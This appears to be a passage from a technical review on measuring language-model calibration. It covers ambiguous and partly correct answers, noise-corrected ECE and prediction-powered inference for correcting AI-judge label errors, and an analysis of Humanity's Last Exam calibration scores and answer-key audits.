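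A model's uncertainty can look low on an ambiguous question because the model settles on one interpretation. Asked "Who won the championship in 2024?", for example, it may assume one sport and answer consistently. In tests, models showed less uncertainty on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong, although some models' verbalized confidence did reflect the ambiguity.

For an ambiguous question, the probability that an answer is what the asker wanted is

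Σ P(reading) × P(answer is correct under that reading)

summed over the possible readings. If 70% of askers mean football and 30% basketball, a model that is certain of the football champion should give that team a confidence of 0.7, unless it also won at basketball. If the model instead answers "In football, it was..." and names the team, its statement is true under either reading and can deserve a confidence near 1. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether the label records that the statement is true or that it is what the asker wanted.

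Sampling several answers from a model doesn't reliably measure how ambiguous a question is. The answers may match because they all rest on the same reading of the question, or differ because the model lacks the relevant facts. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends estimating ambiguity from the question's plausible readings, without generating any answers.

### Partly correct answers

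When an answer is neither right nor wrong, such as a program that passes 7 of 10 tests or an explanation that 7 of 10 annotators accept, the evaluator can replace the 0-or-1 correctness label with a grade z between 0 and 1. A model is then calibrated if its answers with confidence c have an average grade of c. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that the formulas for ECE and the Brier score stay the same except that z replaces the label. In binned ECE, a bin's average grade therefore replaces its share of correct answers.

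Confidence then means the expected grade, so the evaluator must ask the model for that and not for the probability of being entirely right. Other parts of the calculation do change:

- **The lowest possible Brier score.** A calibrated model's Brier score is now the average variance of the grades at each confidence, which can be much smaller than with 0-or-1 labels. If every answer is exactly half right, a confidence of 0.5 scores 0. If half the answers are right and half wrong, the same confidence scores 0.25. The ECE is zero in both cases.
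- **The correction for chance.** The term acc(1 − acc) in the corrected squared gap becomes the variance of the grades in the bin. Using the old term would subtract too much.
- **AUROC.** It needs right and wrong answers, so the evaluator must choose a cut-off for the grades or use a rank correlation instead.
- **The effect of grading errors.** Binned ECE can be off by at most the average absolute error in the grades, by the same argument as for wrong labels.

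An answer that is certainly half right has the same expected grade as one that is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. To distinguish these cases, *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) compares two distributions over a grading scale, such as 0 to 5. One represents the model's confidence in each grade, and the other represents how plausible the evaluator considers each grade.

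Yang and colleagues tested graded calibration on 500 prompts with three to five instructions each and 500 programming problems. Each answer's grade was the share of instructions it followed or tests it passed, and the models stated the share they expected. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models got better grades than the smaller one, and its ECE was 5.8 points lower on the instructions and 8.0 points lower on the programs. When the researchers reweighted the larger model's answers to match the smaller model's distribution of grades, its ECE was higher than the smaller model's, by 3.1 points on the instructions and 8.5 points on the programs.

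They conclude that the larger model's advantage came from better answers, not better confidence. But reweighting by grade can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them, reweighting its answers so that only 50% are right produces a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. Matching a stronger model to a weaker one lowers the stronger model's grades in this way, so the reversal doesn't establish that the smaller model is better calibrated.

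### Long answers with many claims

A biography may contain 20 claims, some true and some false. An evaluator can grade the whole text by its share of true claims, or give each claim its own confidence and 0-or-1 label. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares the two approaches for seven models, using GPT-4o to extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia and Google results.

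Calibration usually looked worse for single claims than for whole answers. For biographies by Llama-3-8B, the ECE was 10.0% for claims and 5.6% for whole answers. Confidence in a claim was based on how many other sampled biographies supported it. Averaging within an answer can hide miscalibration, as a wide bin can. Suppose each answer has one claim at 0.9 confidence and one at 0.5, and both kinds are true 70% of the time. The average confidence and the average grade are both 0.7, so the whole answers look perfectly calibrated, but the ECE for the claims is 0.2.

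The Brier scores differed much more, at 17.8% for claims and 3.3% for whole answers. This difference is weaker evidence about calibration, because the share of true claims in an answer varies less than individual 0-or-1 labels do, and that alone lowers the score.

Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims in the biography it writes will be false. A thousand claims from 50 answers therefore contain less information than a thousand claims from separate answers, and error bars calculated as if the claims were independent are too narrow. An evaluator who uses the bootstrap should resample whole answers.

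Calibration can also change over the course of an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks in which the correct value of every part is known in advance, so no grader has to judge the claims. The expected calibration error (ECE) of average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answers to above 0.5 near the end.

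*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) counts a text as calibrated if a reader who uses it to forecast the answers to related questions makes calibrated forecasts. This accounts for hedges such as "probably" and for how much each claim matters to the questions asked. But a model's score then also depends on the reader, since one reader may take "probably" to mean 0.6 and another 0.9.

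## Can calibration be estimated correctly from imperfect labels?

An evaluator can estimate calibration correctly from imperfect labels if the grader's error rates are known and the same at every confidence level. If the rates vary with confidence, the evaluator needs gold labels from each part of the confidence range, usually several hundred in total.

### Undoing the grader's errors

At any confidence level, the measured accuracy is a + (b − a)P, where P is the true accuracy and a and b are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the grader accepts. Solving for P gives

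P = (measured accuracy − a)/(b − a)

With the strict grader from the earlier examples (a = 0.05, b = 0.85), a perfectly calibrated model had a measured ECE of 0.07. At a confidence of 0.9, its measured accuracy was 0.77. The formula corrects this to (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.90. It also recovers the true accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1 at the other two confidence levels, so the corrected ECE is zero.

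The correction is only as good as the error rates. If the evaluator believes that b is 0.90 instead of 0.85, the three corrected accuracies are 0.85, 0.47 and 0.09, and the ECE is 0.03. In general, if the evaluator uses the rates a′ and b′, the corrected accuracy is off by

[(1 − P)(a − a′) + P(b − b′)]/(b′ − a′)

as Hanada and Futami show. A mistake about b therefore matters most where the model is usually right, and a mistake about a matters most where it is usually wrong.

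Even with the right rates, the correction enlarges chance errors because it divides them by b − a. The table shows the effect for a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 0.9. It uses the rates that Feng and colleagues measured for three graders, treating the AI judge's averages as error rates.

| Grader | b − a | Standard error of corrected accuracy | Answers needed, relative to perfect labels |
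|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| AI judge, correct or incorrect | 0.78 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| Containment | 0.66 | 0.07 | 5.8 |
| Exact match | 0.17 | 0.22 | 53 |

Inversion can make the labels of a reasonably accurate AI judge usable, but exact match loses so much information that an evaluator would need about 53 times as many answers.

Larger chance errors also raise the ECE of a well-calibrated model. For 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8 in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with perfect labels. With the strict grader, the expected ECE is about 0.11 before correction and 0.05 after. The evaluator can subtract the variance due to chance from each squared gap, as with ordinary labels, but has to divide that variance by (b − a)² first.

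The formula sometimes gives an accuracy above 1 or below 0. In a small bin, this may be chance. In a large bin, it means the rates are wrong for that bin, since no true accuracy can produce a measured accuracy above b or below a. Checking for these impossible values requires no gold labels.

### Noise-corrected ECE step by step

Hanada and Futami turn this inversion into an estimator for several graders, which they call noise-corrected ECE. It works as follows:

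1. Replace each label with a corrected label, (label − a)/(b − a), using the rates of the grader that gave it. For the strict grader, a 1 becomes 1.19 and a 0 becomes −0.06.
2. If several graders labeled the answer, take a weighted average of their corrected labels. A grader whose corrected labels have half the variance gets twice the weight.
3. Group the answers into bins by confidence.
4. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average corrected label and the average confidence.
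5. Average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

The corrected labels have the right average, although no single one is meaningful, since an answer can't be 119% correct. The strict grader accepts 85% of correct answers, so the average corrected label for correct answers is 0.85 × 1.1875 − 0.15 × 0.0625 = 1. It accepts 5% of wrong answers, so the average for those is 0.05 × 1.1875 − 0.95 × 0.0625 = 0.

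Corrected labels also work for any score that is a linear function of the label. Hanada and Futami use this for the logarithmic loss, and it holds for the Brier score too, because (c − y)² equals c² + (1 − 2c)y when y is 0 or 1. In an earlier example, a model was right 80% of the time, but the strict grader made a constant confidence of 0.6 look better than a constant 0.9. With corrected labels, this expression gives a Brier score of 0.20 for 0.6 and 0.17 for 0.9, so 0.9 correctly gets the better score.

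Hanada and Futami prove that, with high probability, noise-corrected ECE differs from the true ECE by no more than the sum of three terms:

- **Binning error.** This is at most L × h, where h is the width of the widest bin and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between accuracy and confidence changes as confidence rises.
- **Sampling error.** With one grader, M bins and n answers, this is at most √(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n)/(b′ − a′), where η is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.
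- **Error in the rates.** With one grader, this is at most the larger of the mistakes in a′ and b′, divided by b′ − a′.

Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 answers into ten equal-width bins, with a 5% chance of failure and L equal to 0.5. If the evaluator uses 0.05 and 0.90 for the strict grader's rates, b′ is too high by 0.05, and the three terms are 0.05, 0.17 and 0.06. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the proof covers the worst case. More answers reduce the sampling error and allow narrower bins, but they don't correct wrong rates. An evaluator who has to estimate the rates doesn't know how wrong they are, and so can't use the sum as a confidence interval.

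### Finding the error rates without gold labels

Labels from one grader aren't enough to estimate its error rates. A measured accuracy of 0.77 could come from a perfect grader and a true accuracy of 0.77, or from the strict grader and a true accuracy of 0.90.

Two graders give three observable shares: how often each grader accepts an answer and how often both accept the same one. That is still too few to estimate five unknowns, the true accuracy and two error rates per grader. Hanada and Futami therefore split the answers into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group, and assume that each grader's error rates are the same in both. The split doubles the observable shares to six but adds only one unknown, because each group has its own true accuracy, so there are now as many shares as unknowns.

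Suppose the two graders produce these shares:

| Group | Grader 1 accepts | Grader 2 accepts | Both accept | Both accept if unrelated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.309 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| High confidence | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.689 | 0.631 | 0.058 |

The "if unrelated" column is the product of the two graders' acceptance shares. Both graders respond to whether an answer is correct, so they accept the same answers more often than this product. If they make their mistakes independently, this is the only reason for the excess, which in each group equals P(1 − P) × (b − a for Grader 1) × (b − a for Grader 2).

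Each grader's acceptance share rises by 0.40 from the low group to the high one, which equals that grader's b − a times the difference in true accuracy between the groups. Dividing each group's excess by the product of the two graders' rises, 0.16, cancels the graders' rates and leaves P(1 − P) divided by the squared difference in accuracy. The results are 0.96 for the low group and 0.36 for the high one, and only accuracies of 0.4 and 0.9 fit both. The difference in accuracy is therefore 0.5, so b − a is 0.40/0.5 = 0.8 for both graders. For Grader 1, a is 0.37 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.05 and b is 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85.

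Three graders' labels are enough to estimate the rates without confidence groups. Their labels for an answer can combine in eight ways, and the shares of answers with each combination give seven independent values for seven unknowns. Hanada and Futami estimate the rates with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the rates, uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the rates stop changing.

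In both cases the evaluator must also assume that at least one grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Otherwise the data would fit equally well with "correct" and "wrong" swapped. The estimates become unstable if b − a is small, and with two graders they also become unstable if the groups have similar accuracy.

### How well noise-corrected ECE works

In one set of simulations, three graders accepted 8%, 13% and 18% of the wrong cases and rejected 16%, 11% and 6% of the correct ones. Hanada and Futami estimated these rates from the labels alone and compared noise-corrected ECE with the true ECE over 200 repetitions. When they used all 8,000 cases both to estimate the rates and to compute the score, the average error was about 0.004 for two miscalibrated predictors, whose true ECEs were 0.090 and 0.083, and 0.013 for a perfectly calibrated one. Splitting the cases between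 the two tasks raised the errors to between 0.006 and 0.020.

A plain majority vote did nearly as well for one of the miscalibrated predictors. With independent errors at these rates, the vote accepts about 4% of wrong answers and rejects about 3% of correct ones, so few label errors remain.

Noise-corrected ECE still overstates small calibration errors, because the correction doesn't remove the part of ECE that is due to chance. In another simulation, a recalibrated predictor had a true ECE of 0.006, but its noise-corrected ECE averaged 0.023 on 4,000 test cases with 16 bins.

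Hanada and Futami also used the corrected labels for recalibration, on four datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical spending. Each case had two to four simulated annotators. The average ECE against the original labels was 8.0% before recalibration. Three recalibration methods raised it to between 10.1% and 14.8% when fitted to the raw annotations, and lowered it to between 1.4% and 6.3% when fitted to the corrected labels. Even with corrected labels, temperature scaling made the medical-spending models slightly less calibrated. The test conditions were favorable because the simulated annotators satisfied the correction's assumptions.

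A test on CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs with three human labels each, was harder because nothing guaranteed those assumptions. The researchers reduced the ten classes to animals and vehicles and took the confidence from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They recalibrated it by replacing each confidence with the average label in its bin, using either raw or corrected labels. The original CIFAR-10 labels served as the reference:

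| Predictor | ECE against reference labels | ECE against raw votes | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 2.13% | 2.83% | 2.44% |
| Recalibrated on raw votes | 4.35% | 0.45% | 4.70% |
| Recalibrated on corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% | 0.48% |

When evaluated against the reference labels, recalibrating on corrected labels succeeded and recalibrating on the raw votes failed. Evaluating against the raw votes gave the opposite result, and recalibrating on those votes appeared very successful. Noise-corrected ECE ranked all three predictors correctly without using the reference labels.

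Reducing the labels to animals and vehicles probably made the test easier, since confusing a cat with a dog no longer counts as a mistake. The method also assumes that each case has one right answer, so it doesn't suit questions that informed people disagree on.

### An earlier correction for classifiers

Penso and colleagues had already corrected the accuracy of each bin for classifiers with several classes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* describes their noise-robust adaptive ECE, in which "adaptive" means that the bins hold equal numbers of predictions. Suppose there are k classes and a share ε of the labels has been replaced at random with one of the other classes. A correct prediction then matches its label with probability 1 − ε, and a wrong one matches by accident with probability ε/(k − 1). These are b and a, so the corrected accuracy of a bin is

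(measured accuracy − ε/(k − 1))/(1 − ε − ε/(k − 1))

With 20% wrong labels and seven classes, as in the skin-lesion test described earlier, b − a is about 0.77. When fitting a recalibration method, Penso and colleagues set any corrected accuracy above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. This always moves the estimate closer to the true accuracy, which must lie between 0 and 1.

The method can also handle labeling errors that depend on the true class. If doctors label 20% of malignant lesions benign but only 5% of benign ones malignant, no single pair of rates fits, and the measured accuracy of a bin depends on how many malignant lesions it holds. The evaluator therefore counts how often each predicted class occurs with each label in a bin, and divides by the bin's size to get a matrix M′. A second matrix, T, holds the probability that each true class receives each label. If label errors depend only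 on the true class, then M′ = MT, where M is the matrix that correct labels would give. The corrected accuracy is the sum of the diagonal of M′T⁻¹.

This handles the confidence-dependent errors that arise because a model is more confident about some classes than others. It doesn't carry over to free-form answers, which have no fixed list of classes. The thesis reports that recalibration with this measure gave results comparable to recalibration with correct labels.

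### Two corrections that use gold labels

If people can check a sample of the answers, the evaluator can measure the grader's errors directly. The evaluator can use this sample in two main ways, which researchers have mostly studied for estimating a model's overall accuracy.

The inversion formula with a and b estimated from gold labels is known as the **Rogan-Gladen estimator**, after two epidemiologists who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges and give a confidence interval based on the variance

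[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − P)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + P² × b(1 − b)/m₁]/(b − a)²

where p is the share of n answers that the judge accepts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the gold sample. The first part is the chance error in p, and the other two come from estimating a and b.

**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the gold sample and subtracts it, without estimating a and b. Suppose a judge accepts 61% of 1,000 answers. On a gold sample of 200 other answers, it accepts 60% and people accept 70%. The judge is too low by 10 points on average, so the PPI estimate is 71%. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the 70% that people accepted and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's 61% and 60%. The fraction is larger for better judges, so a useless judge doesn't make the estimate worse.

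For the strict grader and a true accuracy of 0.7, the usual variance formulas give these standard errors with 1,000 judge labels and 200 gold labels:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.032 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.034 |
| PPI | 0.028 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.024 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen estimate is slightly worse than using the gold labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens for a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Even with unlimited judge labels, the estimate beats the gold labels alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the estimate helps only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

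The ranking of the methods holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI never has a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that for 0-or-1 labels no method in a broad class beats tuned PPI. They assume that the gold sample is drawn at random from the data. In their simulations, tuned PPI gave confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

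They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and a tenth of the votes served as gold labels. The judges were poor, with b − a between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. By the textbook formula, the roughly 40 to 50 gold labels alone would have given widths of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

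### When error rates don't carry over

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which is that its gold labels can come from other questions or another model, provided that the judge's a and b are the same there. PPI needs gold labels from a population with the same average judge error, which changes with the model's accuracy. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, and the model's true accuracy is 0.5. By their formulas, PPI gives an estimate of 0.4 if the gold sample's accuracy is 0.25 and 0.6 if it is 0.75, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives 0.5 in both cases.

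This matters for calibration because accuracy should differ between confidence bins. With the strict grader, the calibrated model's measured accuracy is too low by 0.05 on average, but by 0.13 at a confidence of 0.9. Adding 0.05 to every bin corrects the model's overall accuracy but not its reliability diagram. The accuracies in the bins become 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, and the ECE falls only from 0.07 to about 0.05.

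Rogan-Gladen fails when a and b themselves change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracies of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
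| Raw judge labels | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of rates for both models | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| Tuned PPI, separate gold labels | −0.009 | +0.149 |

In biology, the judge's b − a was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of rates for both models, the correction moved the estimate further from the truth and gave a 95% interval of −0.49 to −0.19, entirely on the side of the wrong model. With separate rates, the interval was −0.64 to 0.53, too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI favored the correct model but overestimated its lead, and its interval of 0.06 to 0.24 narrowly missed the true value.

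The mathematics result is more worrying because the two values of b − a were close enough for the difference to be due to chance, so there was no sign of a problem beforehand. The shared rates still produced an interval, −0.16 to −0.03, that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends publishing b − a for each model with its confidence interval, and drawing weaker conclusions when b − a is low or differs between models.

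### Errors that vary with confidence

Noise-corrected ECE applies the same rates to every bin, so it can fail in the same way within a single model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The less confident answers are longer, and the grader rejects more correct answers when they are long. It accepts 95% of the correct answers at 0.9 confidence but only 65% of those at 0.5, and it accepts 5% of the wrong answers at both levels. An evaluator who measures the rates on a random gold sample finds that a is 0.05 and b is about 0.84.

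| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Corrected with a = 0.05, b = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The correction worsens the ECE from 0.095 with the raw labels to 0.12. The model now looks underconfident at 0.9 and overconfident at 0.5. The only sign that something is wrong is an accuracy of 1.02, which is impossible.

The experiments with answer length and shuffled judge scores suggest that errors like these are realistic. An evaluator can look for them by estimating b separately for the more confident and less confident halves of the gold sample. With 100 correct answers in each half, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.10 between the two estimates, so this test detects only fairly large effects.

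If the evaluator knows what causes the grader's errors, estimating separate rates can help. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a and b separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining them. For a reliability diagram, the evaluator would have to do this within each bin. The method works only if confidence is unrelated to the grader's errors once answer length is taken into account.

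### Judges that share a reference list

Estimating error rates without gold labels requires graders whose errors are independent, but AI judges that see the same reference answers make correlated errors. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers in a bin, but a tenth of its correct answers are missing from the reference list. Three judges each accept 95% of the answers on the list and 5% of all others, whether right or wrong. Their errors are independent except for those caused by the list.

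The three-grader method will fit these labels perfectly and still give the wrong result. It infers a hidden yes-or-no property that explains why the judges agree, which here is whether an answer is on the list rather than whether it is correct. It therefore estimates that a is 0.05 and b is 0.95, and the corrected accuracy is 0.81, the share of answers on the list. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 0.09. Adding more judges with the same list would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

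Gold labels from people who look up the facts would show that each judge accepts only 86% of correct answers. Correcting the measured accuracy of 0.779 with that rate gives an accuracy of (0.779 − 0.05)/0.81 = 0.90. Gaps in the EVOUNA reference lists affected an even larger share of the correct answers.

Another approach is to learn from gold labels how much weight to give each judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combines the votes of many judges into a probability, then recalibrates it on gold labels. On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 pairs of replies, the average logarithmic loss, which penalizes low probabilities for the true outcome, was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with only the five most accurate. On three other benchmarks, using only the top five raised the loss by 19% to 31%. Weak judges help because their disagreement marks difficult cases, and because a judge that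 is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time once its votes are reversed. Li's theory also assumes that judges' errors are independent, but fitting to gold labels can correct some of the error that results when they are not.

This method needs many gold labels, since half of each benchmark was used to fit the weights. The resulting probabilities also can't simply replace correctness labels in a reliability diagram. They are right on average over all answers, but may be wrong on average at a given level of the tested model's confidence unless that confidence is one of the inputs.

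### Gold labels from every bin

The safest correction is to draw gold labels at random within each confidence bin and apply PPI there. Chen and colleagues study only overall averages, but their formula applies to any group of answers, including a bin:

corrected accuracy of a bin = share the judge accepts + average of (gold label − judge label)

where the average runs over the bin's gold sample. The correction needs no assumption about a and b. The judge can be strict in one bin and lenient in another, and its errors can depend on length, topic or anything else, because each bin's gold sample reflects its own mix of answers.

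In the example with long answers, the judge's labels are too low by 0.04 on average at a confidence of 0.9 and by 0.15 at 0.5. Adding these amounts to the measured accuracies of 0.86 and 0.35 gives 0.90 and 0.50, so the ECE returns to zero, apart from random variation.

The price is the number of gold labels. The following figures are derived from the standard variance formulas for the strict grader, assuming that the judge has labeled many more answers in each bin. They show roughly how many gold labels a bin needs for its corrected accuracy to be within 0.05 of the truth 95% of the time:

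| True accuracy in the bin | Gold labels alone | PPI | Tuned PPI | Tuned PPI, with extra checks of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 138 | 189 | 93 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 172 | 140 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 384 | 150 | 136 | 131 |

Plain PPI is worse than gold labels alone in the most accurate bin, because the judge is wrong there more often than the model is. Tuned PPI avoids this.

The last column comes from sampling accepted and rejected answers separately. At a true accuracy of 0.9, the strict grader accepts 77% of the answers, and more than 99% of those are correct, so checking them reveals little. It rejects the other 23%, of which about 59% are correct. A total of 47 gold labels is enough if about two-thirds of them go to rejected answers. The evaluator has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of all answers, which here gives 0.77 × 0.994 + 0.23 × 0.587 = 0.90.

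Getting a margin of 0.05 in every bin of a ten-bin diagram takes roughly 500 to 1,300 gold labels, depending on how accurate the model is. A margin of 0.10 takes about a quarter as many. An evaluator who wants only the signed gap, which depends on overall accuracy, can use fewer gold labels. In the earlier example, about 200 gold labels and 1,000 judge labels gave a standard error of 0.024, which corresponds to a margin of just under 0.05.

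ECE itself needs more care, because chance gaps between confidence and corrected accuracy add up over the bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidences near 0.8, and each of ten equal bins has 50 randomly chosen gold labels. Tuned PPI gives an expected ECE of about 0.03, almost the same as 100 gold labels per bin would give without a judge. The judge therefore cuts the human labeling by about half, but the chance error still has to be subtracted. Four or five wider bins would also reduce this error, at the risk of hiding gaps that cancel within a bin.

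The gold labels also contain errors, and no correction removes them. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong, the corrected ECE can be off by up to 0.03, no matter how many answers people check.

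## How far can published calibration claims be trusted?

A published calibration error of 70% almost certainly reflects real overconfidence, but wrong labels could account for much of a 20% error. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the 2,500-question test described at the start, is the best example because several groups have audited its answer key and one has rescored models with a corrected key.

### How HLE computes its calibration error

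Phan and colleagues compute HLE's RMS calibration error from the models' stated confidences and the AI judge's labels, using code by Hendrycks and colleagues with its default settings. The open-source library pytorch-ood includes a version of that code, shown in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. The code sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into bins of 100, adds any leftover answers to the last bin, and applies the usual RMS formula.

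With 2,500 answers there are 25 bins. By the K/(6N) formula, a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 4% by chance, which is small compared with most published HLE calibration errors.

A bug in the library's code stops its loop one bin early, which leaves the 100 or more most confident answers out of the sum. HLE's own script appears to do the same, judging by its published scores. The figures in the table come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by Scale AI, which built HLE with the Center for AI Safety. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

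| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57% |
| o3-mini, text questions only | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83% |

An RMS calibration error that covers every bin can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. All four published errors are smaller. Rounding can't explain this for the last three models, but leaving out the top bin can. For o1, leaving it out removes 4% of the weight, which lowers an error of 85.0 to 85.0 × √0.96 = 83.3. For o3-mini, which answered only the roughly 2,150 text questions, the top bin holds about 150 answers, or 7%, and leaving it out lowers an error of 82.6 to 82.6 × √0.93 = 79.7.

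Wrongly leaving out the top bin lowers the score by only a few percent of its value for very overconfident models. It can matter more when the score is low. If a model scores 20% without its top bin and has a 50-point gap in that bin, the full score would be about 22%.

Missing confidences can have a larger effect, because the judge records them as 100%. Suppose a model runs out of tokens before answering 10% of the questions and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. If the evaluator sends the unfinished responses to the judge, they alone produce an error of 32%, or 24% without the top bin. A high calibration error may therefore reflect unfinished responses as well as overconfidence.

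Different evaluation software can also give different calibration results. Until December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the HLE test didn't combine a model's confidences properly when an evaluator ran each question several times, so the calibration error it reported in those cases was unreliable.

### From 89% to 20%

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports calibration errors above 70% for most models. This fairly describes the models of 2024 and early 2025, but the paper also lists GPT-5, which had a lower error of 50%.

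By late November 2026, Scale's HLE leaderboard listed calibration errors for 53 models. Twenty-five of them were still above 70%, nearly all for models with low accuracy. The 14 models with an accuracy above 25% had errors between 20% and 57%. The top of the leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy, looked like this:

| Place | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
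| 1 | 54.8% | 39% | 94 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20% | 67 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51% | 97 |
| 4 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 46.1% | not listed | |
| 5 | 44.5% | 51% | 96 |
| 6 | 44.3% | 38% | 82 |

The last column gives a rough idea of how confident each model was. If a model is overconfident by about the same amount at every confidence level, its calibration error is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its calibration error gives roughly its mean confidence. If the amount of overconfidence varies, the mean confidence is lower than this sum.

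The sum is 92 for GPT-4o and 94 for the model in first place. The leading model may therefore be just as confident on average as GPT-4o was, and have a much lower calibration error only because it gets more questions right. The model in second place must have been less confident, because its mean confidence can't be much above 67%.

That second-place score probably leaves out about 110 of the exam's 2,500 questions. The leaderboard gives the accuracy as 46.50% ± 2.00, and a margin that wide implies about 2,390 answers. An accuracy of 46.50% is also impossible with 2,500 answers, since each one counts for 0.04%. If the model had failed all the missing questions and the judge had recorded 100% confidence each time, an RMS error over all the bins would be about 29% instead of 20%.

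### Was o3 better calibrated than earlier models?

In April 2025, o3 scored 34%, far below o1's 83% (lower is better). To test whether o3's confidence had become more informative, Han and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that kept its answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. The baseline for o3 scored 36%, so o3 was barely better than random. For the other three models, the baselines scored 39% to 45%, much better than the models' own confidences.

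They also plotted accuracy in ten equal-width bins and saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Their explanation was that o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole range, while o1 was nearly always confident. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

Their figures allow a slightly more favorable reading. If o3's accuracy had been about 20% at every confidence level, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) would have ranged from −20 to +80 points, and its calibration error would have been about 40%. The published error of 34% is no larger than o3's average gap, so the gap could have varied only a little. Either accuracy rose with confidence more than it appears to in the plot, or the confidences were less evenly spread than Han and colleagues describe.

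Random confidence is also an easy baseline to beat. If o3 had given every answer a confidence of 20%, its calibration error would have been about 4%, all of it due to chance.

### What the audits of the answer key found

HLE's method of selecting questions tends to concentrate errors in the answer key. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it, though one model could get a multiple-choice question right. This filter also lets through easy questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. If every question with a wrong key passed, an error rate below 3% among the attempts would be enough to make 15% of the surviving keys wrong. Human reviewers then examined the questions, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full.

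The organizers later paid for two audits, each of which had students from top US universities fully solve 200 questions. After the first audit, the organizers removed or revised problem questions. The 15.4% estimate of expert disagreement comes from the second audit and, with a sample of 200, has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, reported a higher rate for chemistry and biology. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues found that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only answers in those subjects conflicted with published evidence.

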